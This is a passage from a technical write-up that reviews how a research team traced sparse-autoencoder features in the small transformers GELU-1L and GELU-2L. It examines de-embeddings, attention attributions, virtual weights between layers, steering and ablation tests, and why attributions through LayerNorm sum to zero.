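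For head 3, the top token in the de-embedding was "Illustration", which has no apparent connection with code. Putting it in a few test prompts seemed to have no effect on the feature, and the team suspected an artefact of the linear approximation. However, they did not examine the QK circuits for this feature. Head 3 may not attend to "Illustration" from `('`, in which case the token would have no effect in prompts even if its de-embedding score were accurate. Computing the attention score would test this explanation. Path patching the head's output as if it had attended to "Illustration" would test whether the linear approximation was at fault.

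### "It is"

In its top examples, feature 4542 activated on the token "is" after "it" or "It", often with punctuation before the pronoun. The feature most raises the logits of tokens such as "advis", "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended", which fit impersonal phrases like "It is advisable that".

With LayerNorm frozen, "is" ranked first in the de-embedding and "are" second. Differentiating through LayerNorm gave mostly uninterpretable tokens, although "Is" ranked second. A gradient through LayerNorm has almost no component along the stream (see the previous section). The embedding of "is" makes up part of the stream at the base point, so differentiating through LayerNorm may remove some of the direction that detects the word.

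The pronoun reaches the MLP through attention. Head 0 contributed most, through tokens like "it", and the top three tokens in its de-embedding were variants of "it". Head 1 contributed less, through the same tokens and slightly through punctuation. None of the top twenty tokens in Head 1's de-embedding had any visible connection with the feature, and they included fragments such as "stitial", "undes" and "consc".

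The team put some of these fragments in front of "it is" and compared the feature's activation with its activation on ordinary prompts:

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| then it is | 1.390 |
| stitial it is | 1.521 |
| undes it is | 1.626 |
| , it is | 1.733 |
| It is | 1.820 |
| . It is | 1.903 |
| . It are | 0.151 |

Both fragments gave a higher activation than "then", by 0.13 and 0.24. This agrees with the de-embedding, but "then" is the only ordinary word in the comparison. If "then" lowers the activation, many other tokens would also give higher activations. Testing random tokens in the same position would show whether the fragments are unusual.

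The comma gave a higher activation than either fragment, even though no punctuation appeared near the top of head 1's list. The full stop ranked only 9,097th there, but adding it to "It is" raised the activation by 0.083. The list for head 1 is therefore a poor guide to which preceding tokens matter most. Its scores may still be correct, because the de-embedding assumes equal attention to every token and covers only one head, and other heads may also carry information about punctuation. The small rise from adding the full stop may not be due to punctuation, because the extra token also shifts the positions of "It" and "is" and gives every head one more token to attend to.

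The verb matters far more than the token before the pronoun. Replacing "is" with "are" after ". It" reduced the activation from 1.903 to 0.151. In the de-embedding, "are" ranks second of 48,262 tokens, which correctly predicted that it could activate the feature but gave little indication of how weakly. Every reported prompt for this feature contains "it" or "It", so the evidence for head 0's role comes only from the attribution and the de-embedding.

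### The ending of "doesn't"

Feature 10996 is active on `'t`, the token that ends "doesn't", "don't" and "won't". To see its weaker activations too, the team sampled examples evenly across its activation range. At the lower levels, it was also active on misspellings such as "dont" and "didnt". The de-embedding matched these examples, with `'t` scoring highest and "wont", "didnt", "not" and "Not" also scoring high. The logit weights were less informative. They were highest for "s" and for punctuation followed by a quotation mark, which did not match the examples.

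Examples cannot show whether the feature detects `'t` alone or also requires the first part of the word, because `'t` almost never occurs without "don", "can", "won" or a similar token before it. Only the second kind of feature would need attention, since only an attention head can bring in information from the preceding token.

Attention contributed very little according to direct score attribution. On one example, all source tokens together contributed 0.34, excluding the marker that opens every prompt and the attention sublayer's bias. Head 1 contributed slightly through the `'t` token itself, which ranked 35th in that head's de-embedding. But when the team used resample ablation, replacing the attention output with one from a prompt and token on which the feature was not active, the feature's activation changed by 1.1226, more than three times the attributed amount.

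They suggest that the ablation includes nonlinear effects of the MLP, which the attribution leaves out. To see how this could happen, suppose a feature reads two neurons with weights 1 and −1. The neurons' inputs are 3 and 1, and attention contributes 2 to each. The slopes of GELU at 3 and 1 are 1.01 and 1.08, so the two contributions almost cancel and attention's attribution is about −0.14. Removing attention moves the inputs to 1 and −1. The first neuron's output falls by 2.15, but the second's falls by only 1.00 because GELU flattens out below zero. The feature's score therefore falls by 1.15, whereas the attribution implies a rise of about 0.14.

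This kind of cancellation can happen in many ways for a dense feature. At the base point, the positive and negative weights of many active neurons may nearly cancel along the direction of the attention output. A large change can then switch off some of these neurons, so that the remaining weights no longer nearly cancel.

LayerNorm could also introduce nonlinearity, because replacing the attention output changes the divisor. For example, if the embedding contributed 5 to the raw score, a 10 per cent larger divisor would reduce that contribution by about 0.45, even if the MLP were linear.

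However, the two figures also use different baselines. The attribution of 0.34 compares these source tokens with zero, while the ablation compares the whole attention output $c$ with another output $c'$, so the matching linear estimate is $n \cdot (c - c')$. The sublayer's bias cancels because it is the same in both outputs, but the contributions of the other prompt's tokens remain, as does any change in how much the heads attend to the opening marker. If these differences added 0.78, a perfectly linear model would produce both results. The differences could add that much if, for example, the tokens in the other prompt pushed the feature's score down.

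The team concluded that linearisation was misleading here. The estimate of 0.34 is a bad guide to what this ablation does, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from linearising. Finding out would require computing $n \cdot (c - c')$ for the same pair of prompts, which takes a single dot product once both outputs are available, but the team does not report this figure. It is also unclear what attention does for this feature. It may bring in the first part of the word, or the other prompt's attention output may contain something that suppresses the feature.

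### "Is" in texts about theology and politics

Feature 4958 is active mainly on "is" and occasionally on other forms of the verb "to be". It is distinguished by the subject of the text, as its top examples concern theology and politics. Its logit weights are not very informative. The tokens with the highest weights include "rael", which could follow "is" to spell "israel", as well as "manifested", "violated", "aroused" and "assertEquals", a function name from software testing unrelated to either subject.

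The token "is" ranked first in the de-embedding, ahead of other forms of the verb. Its embedding is the same in every text, so it cannot explain why the feature activates more strongly for some subjects than others. Information about the subject has to come through attention, and two heads had high attributions.

Head 0 tended to attend from "is" to the same "is", which added a second contribution from that word. Its de-embedding contained forms of the verb, such as "be", "was", "is" and "been". Head 4 supplied the subject, contributing through "Plato", "spirit" and "ism" (as in "fundamentalism") in the three examples shown. Its de-embedding had related top tokens, such as "mythology", "soul", "urrection" (the end of "resurrection"), "existential", "Death" and "Divine".

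This is the clearest of the four traces. The attributions show which tokens head 4 used in particular texts, the de-embedding shows which tokens it could use in any text, and both lists have the same theme. However, both methods depend on the same kind of gradient, so they are not independent tests of the linearisation. The listed tokens also suggest religion and philosophy much more than politics, so the political half of the description depends mainly on the top examples. The team reports no test prompts for this feature. A direct test would replace one word that head 4 attends to, such as "soul", with a neutral word and keep the rest of the sentence fixed.

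### Token plus context

In all four traces, the embedding identifies the current token. In three of them, one or two heads add information about the context: signs of code for `('`, a pronoun for "it is", and a subject for the theological "is". The team suggests this could be a general mechanism for features that detect a token in a particular context, and describes the pronoun case as a motif for features that detect pairs of adjacent tokens.

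Adding the contributions of the token and the context can act like requiring both, because the autoencoder's encoder bias subtracts a threshold from the sum. If the token contributes 2, the context contributes 1, and the feature activates above 2.5, neither is enough alone, but together they are. This is less strict than a logical "and", because an unusually strong context could make up for a weaker token. This may be how ". It are" slightly activates the "it is" feature.

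The pattern follows partly from the architecture. Only the heads carry information from earlier tokens to the MLP, so any feature that depends on both the current token and earlier ones will look like token plus context when traced. The more informative finding is that the context came mainly from one or two of the eight heads, and that the tokens these heads respond to often had a recognisable theme. There were exceptions, such as the list for head 1 in the "it is" trace and "Illustration" in the `('` trace.

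It is also hard to know how common the pattern is. Bricken and colleagues treat their studies of single features as an existence proof and rely on a separate analysis of many features for claims about the typical one. The four traces here can likewise serve as existence proofs. The Hindi letter shows that de-embedding can reveal an activating token missing from the top examples, and "Illustration" shows that a token can rank first and still have no visible effect in the prompts tried.

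The traces do not show how often the method succeeds, for either features or tokens. If the autoencoder resembled those in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, roughly 6,500 of its features were active often enough to be candidates. Even if the team had drawn all four features at random and traced each successfully, the result would have been compatible with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The choice of features probably favoured the method, because all four are active mainly on one token or a few variants of it. De-embedding is easiest to check on such features, since one knows in advance which token should rank first. A feature that responds to a subject throughout a passage, whatever the current token, would be a harder test, because nearly all of its score should come through attention.

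The prompt checks are similarly limited. The team tried tokens that looked surprising instead of sampling from the lists at fixed ranks, so the checks do not show what share of high-scoring tokens activate a feature. GELU-1L also has only one MLP sublayer, so no trace in it can show how one MLP feature contributes to another.

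## A second-layer feature traced to first-layer features

The team ran its fifth trace on GELU-2L, a two-layer model from the same family as GELU-1L, with the same stream width, vocabulary and number of heads per layer. The input to the second MLP contains the output of the first, so a trace can show how the first MLP's features contribute to a feature of the second. Each MLP has its own autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on that MLP's output.

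The team picked feature 8 of the second MLP's autoencoder because it was one of the first features, by index, that were often active. (It is unrelated to feature 8 of GELU-1L.) In examples sampled across its activation range, it was active mostly on the token `'` after the token `':`, particularly at higher activations. This apostrophe opens a value in a Python dictionary, such as `{'name': 'John'}`. The feature raises the logits of `Male` and `Female` most, and most of the other top tokens also begin with a capital letter.

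There are 162 paths from an embedding to the second MLP, and the team concentrated on the 18 that bypass the second attention sublayer. Of these, one goes straight to the second MLP, one goes through the first MLP, eight go through a first-layer head, and eight go through a first-layer head and then the first MLP.

### The apostrophe's own embedding

The direct path runs from the current token's embedding to the second MLP. Its de-embedding should rank `'` near the top, but the apostrophe ranked 159th, and the ten highest tokens, including `inex`, `έ` and `immer`, were all uninterpretable. Although 159th is within the top 0.4 per cent of the vocabulary, someone who didn't already know what the feature detects would not have found the apostrophe by reading the top of the list.

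The odd tokens could have come from the particular example at which the team took the gradient. To check, they averaged the gradients at the 100 examples that activated the feature most. The apostrophe rose to 87th, but the top tokens, such as `corro`, `deton`, `έ` and `VERY`, were no easier to interpret. The top 200 tokens from the single example and from the average had 119 in common, which the team took as a moderate degree of dependence on the example. Two random sets of 200 tokens would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is far greater than chance, and most of the odd tokens are not specific to one example.

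Averaging the gradients does not remove errors that all the base points share. The feature is strongly active at every base point, so the current token is probably `'` at nearly all of them. De-embedding extrapolates from the embedding of `'` to those of other tokens, and the average gradient may be wrong over that distance in much the same way as each individual gradient.

The team used path patching to measure the effect of actually changing the embedding. They gave the second MLP the embedding of `corro` instead of `'`, while every other component still received `'`. The feature's activation rose by 0.1079, so `corro` pushes the feature up more than `'` does along this path, as the linear approximation predicted. The effect is small compared with the feature's activation of 4.535 on the short prompt `': '`. This result also doesn't show that the feature is active on `corro` in ordinary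 text, where the token would change the outputs of the first MLP and the attention layers as well.

A connection like this can exist without serving any purpose. GELU-2L fits 48,262 token embeddings into 512 dimensions, so any direction that detects the apostrophe will also overlap with the embeddings of unrelated tokens. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for connections that arise because features share dimensions and that worsen the model's predictions or at least don't improve them. If the scores of unrelated tokens follow a bell curve, about eleven of the 48,262 will lie more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance, enough to fill the top ten. About 170 will lie more than 2.7 standard deviations above it, so a real connection of that size would rank roughly where the apostrophe did.

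Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of a large weight between unrelated tokens in a one-layer transformer. On the direct path from the current token's embedding to the output logits, the largest weight for "IN" raised the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is exact because the path contains no MLP and the model has no LayerNorm. Unrelated tokens at the top of a list are therefore not by themselves evidence of linearisation error.

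The team did find linearisation error for `VERY`. They gradually moved the second MLP's input from the embedding of `'` towards the embedding of `VERY`. The feature's activation rose at first, as the gradient predicts, but then levelled off and began to fall.

Two neurons are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a feature gives one neuron a weight of 1 and another a weight of −2, their inputs are 2 and −2, and a patch gradually raises both inputs by 4. At first only the first neuron responds strongly, so the score rises from 2.05 to about 4.0 halfway through. The second neuron's output then increases, and its negative weight brings the score down to 2.09. The tangent at the starting point predicts a final score of 7.07, because the second neuron's output barely changes with its input there.

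The team's intuition was that token embeddings form a discrete set, so points halfway between two of them may not mean much. That is a reason not to interpret the rise at the start of the path. De-embedding is meant to describe only the far end, where the second MLP receives the whole embedding of `VERY`. The gradient fails because it reflects how the model responds to a small step toward that embedding.

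### From the embedding through the first MLP

The current token also affects the second MLP through the first. To trace this path, the team pulled the feature back through the second MLP and then through the first. The top tokens in the de-embedding now included `=”`, `':'` and `="`. All three introduce a value after a key, as in `'name':'John'` or `"address"="123 Greenfield Lane"`. The apostrophe ranked 102nd.

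This list is easier to interpret than the direct path's list, even though it depends on two linear approximations instead of one. The apostrophe's rank improves only on its 159th place from a single base point on the direct path. It is worse than the 87th place from the average of 100 base points, and the team reports no such average for the path through both MLPs.

The apostrophe's low rank may even be correct. De-embedding scores each token without context, and `'` on its own could open a dictionary value, close a string or begin an item in a list. The token `':'` contains the end of the key, the colon and the start of the value, so it is better evidence that a value is beginning. One of the examples with weaker activation contains `="`, which gives this some support. The team does not report running these tokens in test prompts.

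Neither list gives the full effect of changing the current token, because a new token changes the direct path and the first MLP's output together. With $n$ as the pulled-back vector at the second MLP's input and $n_{\text{earlier}}$ as the vector after pulling it back through the first MLP, the combined de-embedding is

$$W_E^\top (n + n_{\text{earlier}}),$$

leaving out what the heads carry from the current position to itself. A token such as `corro` could score high on the direct path but have a negative score through the first MLP that cancels it. The combined list would be the natural one to compare with the tokens on which the feature is active, but the team reports only the separate lists.

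### The colon before it

To distinguish an apostrophe after `':` from other apostrophes, the feature needs information about the preceding token, which has to come through attention. On an example with high activation, direct score attribution assigned most of the first attention sublayer's contribution to head 2, acting on the `':` token just before the apostrophe. The attention scores fit this, since with `'` as the current token, the score for `':` fell steeply when `':` was more than one token away.

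The de-embedding through head 2 to the second MLP was less clear. The tokens `:"` and `:'` ranked fourth and fifth, but the top three were `Î`, `)=\` and `))**(`. On the longer route from head 2, which also passes through the first MLP, `':` ranked first and `":` and `'):` were in the top ten, although `perhaps` came fourth. As with the current token, the path through both MLPs gave a more readable list than the path through only the second.

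The team put three of the unexpected tokens in front of an apostrophe and ran the model:

| Token before `'` | Where it ranked high | Activation of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| `':` | First through head 2 and both MLPs | 4.535 |
| `))**(` | Third through head 2 and the second MLP | 1.038 |
| `perhaps` | Fourth through head 2 and both MLPs | 0.787 |
| `Î` | First through head 2 and the second MLP | Not active |

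The result for `Î` is a useful control because it shows that an apostrophe after an arbitrary token is not enough to activate the feature, so `))**(` and `perhaps` probably do contribute to the activation. Few people would have thought to test either token without the lists. But the highest-ranked token on one list had no effect, and the two that did work gave less than a quarter of the activation that `':` gave.

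As with "Illustration" in the one-layer model, `Î` may have failed because it received too little attention from the head or because of an error in the linear approximation. It may also raise the feature's activation along this path and lower it along another.

The second attention sublayer's total contribution was negative, largely because of its output bias, and the team did not examine it closely. But the bias is the same on every input, so it can't explain why the feature is active on one apostrophe and not on another. The heads could still contribute despite the negative total, for example by detecting that the text is Python or that the position is inside a dictionary. In preliminary de-embeddings, the team could not interpret what these heads respond to, and 144 of the 162 paths go through them.

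### Virtual weights from the first MLP's features

The team also traced the second-layer feature back only as far as the first MLP's 16,384 features, by computing the virtual weight between it and each of them.

Feature 81 had the highest weight. It is also active on `'` after `':`, so the first layer already has a feature for roughly the same pattern. The first MLP can detect this pattern because head 2 delivers information about the colon before the MLP runs, so the MLP receives both the apostrophe and its context. Much of the pattern recognition may happen in this MLP, which may explain why the paths through it were easier to interpret than the direct ones.

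The second-layer feature is not a copy of feature 81, though. One was often highly active on examples where the other was only weakly active. Some of the difference may come from information that feature 81 lacks, such as the output of the second attention sublayer. Some may also come from the autoencoders, which may have divided similar patterns differently in the two layers.

Other features with high weights were harder to relate to the pattern. Feature 11265 was active on `="`, which fits the token list for the path through both MLPs. Feature 10630 was active on a token that the team's code displayed as gibberish.

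The team found that 512 first-layer features had weights more than two standard deviations from the mean, though they had hoped to express the second-layer feature in terms of very few. They concluded that the connections are dense, but said this could be a property of the model or a result of how autoencoders are trained. They suggested training the autoencoders of different layers together to encourage sparse connections, and others have since tried this.

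### What the count of 512 can show

The number of features above such a threshold depends on the shape of the distribution, because a few very large weights raise the standard deviation. If the 16,384 weights were normally distributed, about 370 (2.3 per cent) would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with the 512 (3.1 per cent) observed. If the team also counted features more than two standard deviations below the mean, the expected number would be about 745, which is more than the 512 observed.

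A feature built from a few strong connections would give a much smaller count. Suppose 20 first-layer features had a weight of 50 and the rest were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The 20 large weights would raise the overall standard deviation to about 2, and almost no others would lie above the line. The count therefore supports the team's view that no small group of features dominates the weights.

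The histogram is weaker evidence that the second-layer feature is computed from hundreds of first-layer features. The 16,384 decoder directions lie in a 512-dimensional space, so most of them will overlap somewhat with any given vector. If the directions are spread fairly evenly, even a vector with no functional relation to any of them would produce a roughly bell-shaped histogram, with a few hundred features above the line. Such a histogram could hide a small set of real connections if they were no larger than the biggest accidental ones.

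Olah and colleagues produced this situation deliberately. They trained a small network to reproduce a known set of sparse connections among 128 features, but forced the features through a layer of 16 dimensions. They then measured each connection's importance by how much removing it changed the error. Important and unimportant connections overlapped in size, so no threshold on the raw weights could separate them. They describe their note as very preliminary, and its networks are far simpler than a language model.

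A set of weights can look dense in a histogram and still have very unequal effects. In the one-layer language model of Turner and colleagues, the weights from the token "IN" to the output tokens were roughly normally distributed, and the median weight was about a third as large as the largest. Turner and colleagues also estimated how much each weight affected the model's predictions across the training text. These effects spanned ten orders of magnitude, and the median was 10,000 times smaller than the largest.

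But they did not find that the model became sparse once they accounted for this. They expanded the whole model into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70 per cent with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. Even then, tens of millions of weights remain, while the original model had only 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, although many of these improvements were tiny. They estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total improvement, and 13.6 per cent for 99 per cent. Whether the connections count as sparse therefore depends on how much of the model's performance the explanation has to cover.

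For GELU-2L, the team has no comparable measure of what each connection does in text. They tested how well the virtual weights predict the effect of adding first-layer features to the residual stream, but a weight can predict this effect accurately even if its first-layer feature is never active at the same time as the second-layer feature.

### Connections on a single input

A first-layer feature's contribution is its virtual weight times its activity, so an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weight. The count of 512 covers the whole dictionary and doesn't show how many features contribute to the activation on any one apostrophe.

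The difference can be large. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of activity and weight to trace features in larger language models. Its features come from transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, and on the order of a hundred are active at each token position. If a hundred features of GELU-2L's first MLP were active on an apostrophe and were a random sample of the dictionary, only about three would be among the 512. The true number is probably higher, because the features active where the second-layer feature is strongly active are likely to have larger weights than average. The first MLP's contribution could come mostly from a handful of features, perhaps including feature 81, or from a hundred features of similar importance. The GELU-2L study does not report the individual contributions, which would take only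 one multiplication per active feature to calculate.

Ameisen and colleagues found that they could usually remove about 90 per cent of the nodes in a prompt's graph while losing only about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. Their measure covers everything that leads to the model's output, rather than the inputs to one feature. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers found weights that apply to all prompts harder to understand than these graphs, and give interference as one reason.

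They had more success with such weights after restricting them to a narrow task. For 10,000 addition prompts, they kept only the features active on at least ten of the prompts, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. The same approach would suit the apostrophe feature, because it is easy to generate thousands of short dictionaries with different keys and values. Keeping only the first-layer features active on these dictionaries would remove unused connections, such as one from a feature for an unrelated language.

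The prompts should also include apostrophes that close a string or begin an item in a list. Some first-layer features may have negative virtual weights and be active on those apostrophes, keeping the second-layer feature off. These first-layer features would not appear among the highest weights or in a trace of an example where the second-layer feature is active, but they may partly explain why it is so specific to dictionary values.

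## Intervention tests on the small models

The checks during the five traces covered only a few tokens each. The team also ran more systematic tests. They compared gradients taken at different inputs and measured how well the pulled-back vectors predict the effect of adding something to the residual stream or removing something from it. The linear approximation was usually good on inputs that strongly activate the feature and much worse on inputs that do not.

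### Steering with a pulled-back vector

For the `'t` feature of GELU-1L, the team took the gradient at a strongly activating example to get a vector $n$. They then added $n$ to the activations before the MLP at the last token of five prompts, each made of "The quick brown fox" and one more word.

| Last word | Raw score before | Raw score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
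| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

If the MLP were linear and LayerNorm's divisor constant, adding $n$ would raise the score by the same amount, $n \cdot n$, on every prompt. The actual rise was more than twice as large on "dont" as on "testing", and it grew with the word's initial score. The team found this unsurprising, because inputs that activate the feature probably resemble the base point more than other inputs do.

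The score rose on all five words, so the vector is somewhat useful even on words that do not activate the feature. The test is fairly easy to pass, though. For a small step, the rise at another input is $n \cdot n'$, where $n'$ is the gradient at that input, so any vector less than 90 degrees from the local gradient will raise the score. A harder test would compare the size of each rise with the predicted $n \cdot n$, but the team does not report the length of $n$.

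### How much the gradient changes between inputs

The team then took the gradient at the last token of each of the five prompts and computed its cosine similarity with the gradient for "The quick brown fox doesn't", once with LayerNorm frozen and once differentiating through it. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

| Last word | LayerNorm frozen | LayerNorm differentiated |
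|---|---|---|
| testing | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The more a word activates the feature, the closer its gradient is to the one for "doesn't". With frozen LayerNorm, however, the gradients differ too little in direction to explain the steering results. If they all had the same length, cosines of 0.77 for "testing" and 0.96 for "dont" would make the rise on "testing" about 81 per cent of the rise on "dont", but it was 47 per cent. The gradient may be shorter at "testing", or the slope may change during the step, either in the MLP or in LayerNorm.

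For the GELU-2L feature that detects the opening apostrophe of a dictionary value, the team used 48 examples spread roughly evenly over the range of raw scores. They compared the gradients of every pair:

| Examples compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The 24 strongest with each other | 0.70 |
| The 24 weakest with each other | 0.31 |
| The 24 strongest with the 24 weakest | 0.11 |

Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so even 0.11 is higher than expected by chance. But a vector with that similarity to the local gradient is almost useless for predicting how the feature responds.

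The similarities rose abruptly at about the point where the feature becomes active. The feature's ReLU cannot be the cause, because the team differentiated the raw score, without the ReLU. They suggest that inputs that strongly activate the feature lie in a cluster where the MLP behaves similarly. They were surprised that the weakest examples also resembled each other more than they resembled the strongest ones, and took this as weak evidence of a second cluster.

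A simpler explanation is that the strong examples share a token. The second MLP then receives almost the same embedding and much the same context on all of them, while the weak examples may contain many different tokens. Comparing the strong examples with apostrophes that do not activate the feature, such as those that close a string, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the shared token explains the similarity, agreement among the strong examples is little evidence that de-embedding is reliable.

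The team concluded from the value of 0.70 that one could average the gradients of many strong examples and use that single vector for the feature. If each gradient is first scaled to length one, a mean pairwise similarity of 0.70 implies that the gradients have a similarity of about 0.84 with their average, which is a typical angle of about 33 degrees. The average therefore represents the individual gradients fairly well, but it is better suited to describing the feature in general than to explaining its value on a particular input.

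### Adding first-layer features one at a time

If the second MLP were linear, adding a first-layer feature's decoder direction to the stream would change the apostrophe feature's raw score by exactly the virtual weight between the two features. The team tested this prediction for every feature in the first MLP's dictionary, adding one decoder direction at a time just before the second MLP.

They ran the test on two prompts. At the end of `{'name': '`, where the apostrophe feature is strongly active, the measured changes closely matched the virtual weights. The team found the weights "not effective at all" at the end of `{'name': testing testing`, where the feature is inactive. The changes in the raw score were also smaller on that prompt.

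The team seems to have used the same virtual weights for both prompts, with the gradient taken at an input that activates the feature. If so, the second result, on the inactive prompt, shows that the weights do not carry over to a different kind of input. It does not show that the MLP is more curved around inactive inputs, since virtual weights computed from a gradient at `{'name': testing testing` might have predicted the changes there quite well.

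The gradient similarities suggest that virtual weights computed from one example should carry over poorly to others. If decoder directions are spread evenly over all directions, the correlation between two sets of virtual weights equals the cosine similarity between the vectors they were computed from. Under this assumption, the similarity of 0.11 between the strong and weak groups means that virtual weights from a strong example explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in the weights at a typical weak one. Even between two strong examples, a similarity of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

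The close match on the active prompt also does not guarantee good predictions for the contributions that first-layer features make in real text, because the team added each decoder direction once, without multiplying it by an activity. Decoder directions usually have length one, while an active feature may add several times that amount to the stream.

### Removing the embedding and the attention output

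The most direct test of the attributions compares them with ablations. For each of the five traced features, the team used zero ablation on the token embedding and on the attention sublayer's output, recorded how the feature's activation changed, and compared this with direct score attribution. They used two sets of 200 examples per feature, one with the highest activations and one spread evenly over the range of activations, and they repeated everything with LayerNorm frozen and with LayerNorm differentiated. The team describes the agreement as follows:

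| Feature | Agreement with zero ablation | Better treatment of LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| `('` | Strong on both sets of examples | Little difference |
| "It is" | High when differentiated, but frozen attributions stopped working completely | Differentiating |
| `'t` | Good when differentiated, noticeably worse when frozen, particularly on the evenly spread examples | Differentiating |
| Theological "is" | Decent, but weaker than for the other one-layer features | Freezing, on the evenly spread examples |
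| Apostrophe after `':` (GELU-2L) | Decent on the top examples, far worse on the evenly spread ones | Freezing, by a small margin, on the top examples |

Overall, agreement was better on the top examples, even though the evenly spread examples had a wider range of values. A wider range usually gives a higher correlation if the errors stay the same size, so the errors on the evenly spread examples must have been larger relative to the effects.

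The sharp drop for the GELU-2L feature may again come from applying a vector to inputs it wasn't computed on. The team's description suggests that they computed one vector per feature and treatment and applied it to all the examples. If so, computing a new gradient at each example might restore much of the agreement, but it would require one backward pass per example.

Attributions can also correlate highly with true effects while being far off in size. For example, attributions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with true effects of 3, 6 and 9. So attributions for the `'t` feature could correlate well with the effects of zero ablation even though a resample ablation of attention had over three times the attributed effect in the earlier trace. If the team pooled both components in one correlation, some of the agreement may simply reflect that the embedding nearly always matters more than attention.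 Separate correlations for the two components would show whether attribution also identifies the texts in which attention matters most.

The embedding's attribution covers only its direct path to the MLP, so where the team zeroed the embedding also matters. If the team zeroed it at the start of the model, the attention sublayer also lost its input from the current token, and its output changed. Some of the disagreement would then come from that change rather than from linearisation.

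### Why attributions through LayerNorm sum to zero

The team recommends freezing LayerNorm, but on two of the five features the frozen attributions agreed less well with ablation. This can happen because of what differentiating through LayerNorm does to the pulled-back vector.

Leaving out the mean subtraction and constant factors, LayerNorm divides the stream $x$ by its length. Let $n$ be the vector for the normalised stream, so that the score is $f(x) = n \cdot x / |x|$. By the quotient rule, its gradient is

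$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\left(n - \frac{n \cdot x}{|x|^2}\, x\right).$$

The term after the minus sign is the part of $n$ that is parallel to $x$. Freezing LayerNorm gives $n/|x|$, so the two treatments differ only in whether they keep this part. If the stream is the sum of components $c_1, \dots, c_m$, their differentiated attributions add up to

$$\sum_j \nabla f(x) \cdot c_j = \nabla f(x) \cdot x = \frac{1}{|x|}\left(n \cdot x - \frac{n \cdot x}{|x|^2}\, |x|^2\right) = 0 .$$

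This result also holds when an MLP follows the LayerNorm. Let $g(x)$ be a feature's raw score as a function of $x$, the stream before LayerNorm. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $\lambda$ does not change LayerNorm's output, so $g(\lambda x) = g(x)$ whatever the later layers compute. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives $\nabla g(x) \cdot x = 0$.

Real implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the result approximate. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that the attributions before LayerNorm sum to a fraction $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \text{Var}[x])$ of those after it. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 is left. Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant, which is the same as freezing LayerNorm. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah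 and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that a constant divisor lets the attributions of a division step sum to its output again. (The intercept from the MLP's biases and GELUs remains.)

The gradient correctly gives attributions that total zero, because doubling the whole stream leaves the feature unchanged. But a total of zero makes the attributions hard to read as shares of a score, because the negative attributions cancel the positive ones.

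In a one-layer model the constraint is severe, because the attributions of the current token, attention and position must sum to zero. The token's attribution is also its de-embedding score, so "is" can rank high in the differentiated list for the "it is" feature only if attention and position together have a strongly negative attribution. If the pronoun makes attention's attribution positive, the score of "is" falls, which probably explains why that list was mostly uninterpretable.

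### How far LayerNorm turns a vector

An earlier theoretical result had suggested that the choice would hardly matter. Dunefsky and Cohan consider a vector $n$ whose $d$ entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They prove that for $d \geq 8$ the expected angle between $n$ and the gradient of $n \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(x)$ is less than

$$2 \arccos \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{d-1}} .$$

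This is 5.1 degrees for a stream of width 512 and 2.5 degrees for a width of 2,048. (Their appendix gives the second value for a width of 512, but the model they used, GPT-Neo-1.3B, has a width of 2,048.)

The proof splits the gradient into two projections. One removes the part of $n$ parallel to the stream. The other comes from the mean subtraction and removes the part along the all-ones vector. Removing a direction whose cosine with $n$ is $c$ turns $n$ by $\arcsin |c|$. For a random $n$, the average of $c^2$ is about $1/d$, so each projection turns the vector by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ radians.

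Dunefsky and Cohan also measured the effect of LayerNorm on three vectors from GPT-Neo-1.3B, for predicting pronouns, predicting politicians' parties and telling C from Python. The cosine similarity between the versions with and without LayerNorm was at least 0.998, which is an angle of less than 4 degrees. All three vectors came from paths that pass through attention heads but no MLPs.

The value of 0.32 for "testing" in GELU-1L is consistent with this, because it measures something different from the 0.998. The 0.998 is the similarity between a differentiated and an undifferentiated vector at the same base point, while the 0.32 is the similarity between two differentiated vectors at different base points. The corresponding frozen vectors had a similarity of 0.77. A direct test of the theorem in the small model would compare the frozen and differentiated vectors for a single prompt, but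 the team does not report that comparison.

The reported figures do, however, set a lower limit on how far differentiating turns the vectors. The frozen vectors for "testing" and "doesn't" are 39 degrees apart, and the differentiated ones are 72. By the triangle inequality for angles, differentiating must turn the two vectors by a combined 32 degrees or more. It therefore turns the vector by at least 16 degrees on at least one of the two prompts, over three times the theorem's bound for the expected angle at this width. On that prompt, the cosine between the frozen vector and the stream must be at least about 0.28, compared with a typical 0.04 for a random vector.

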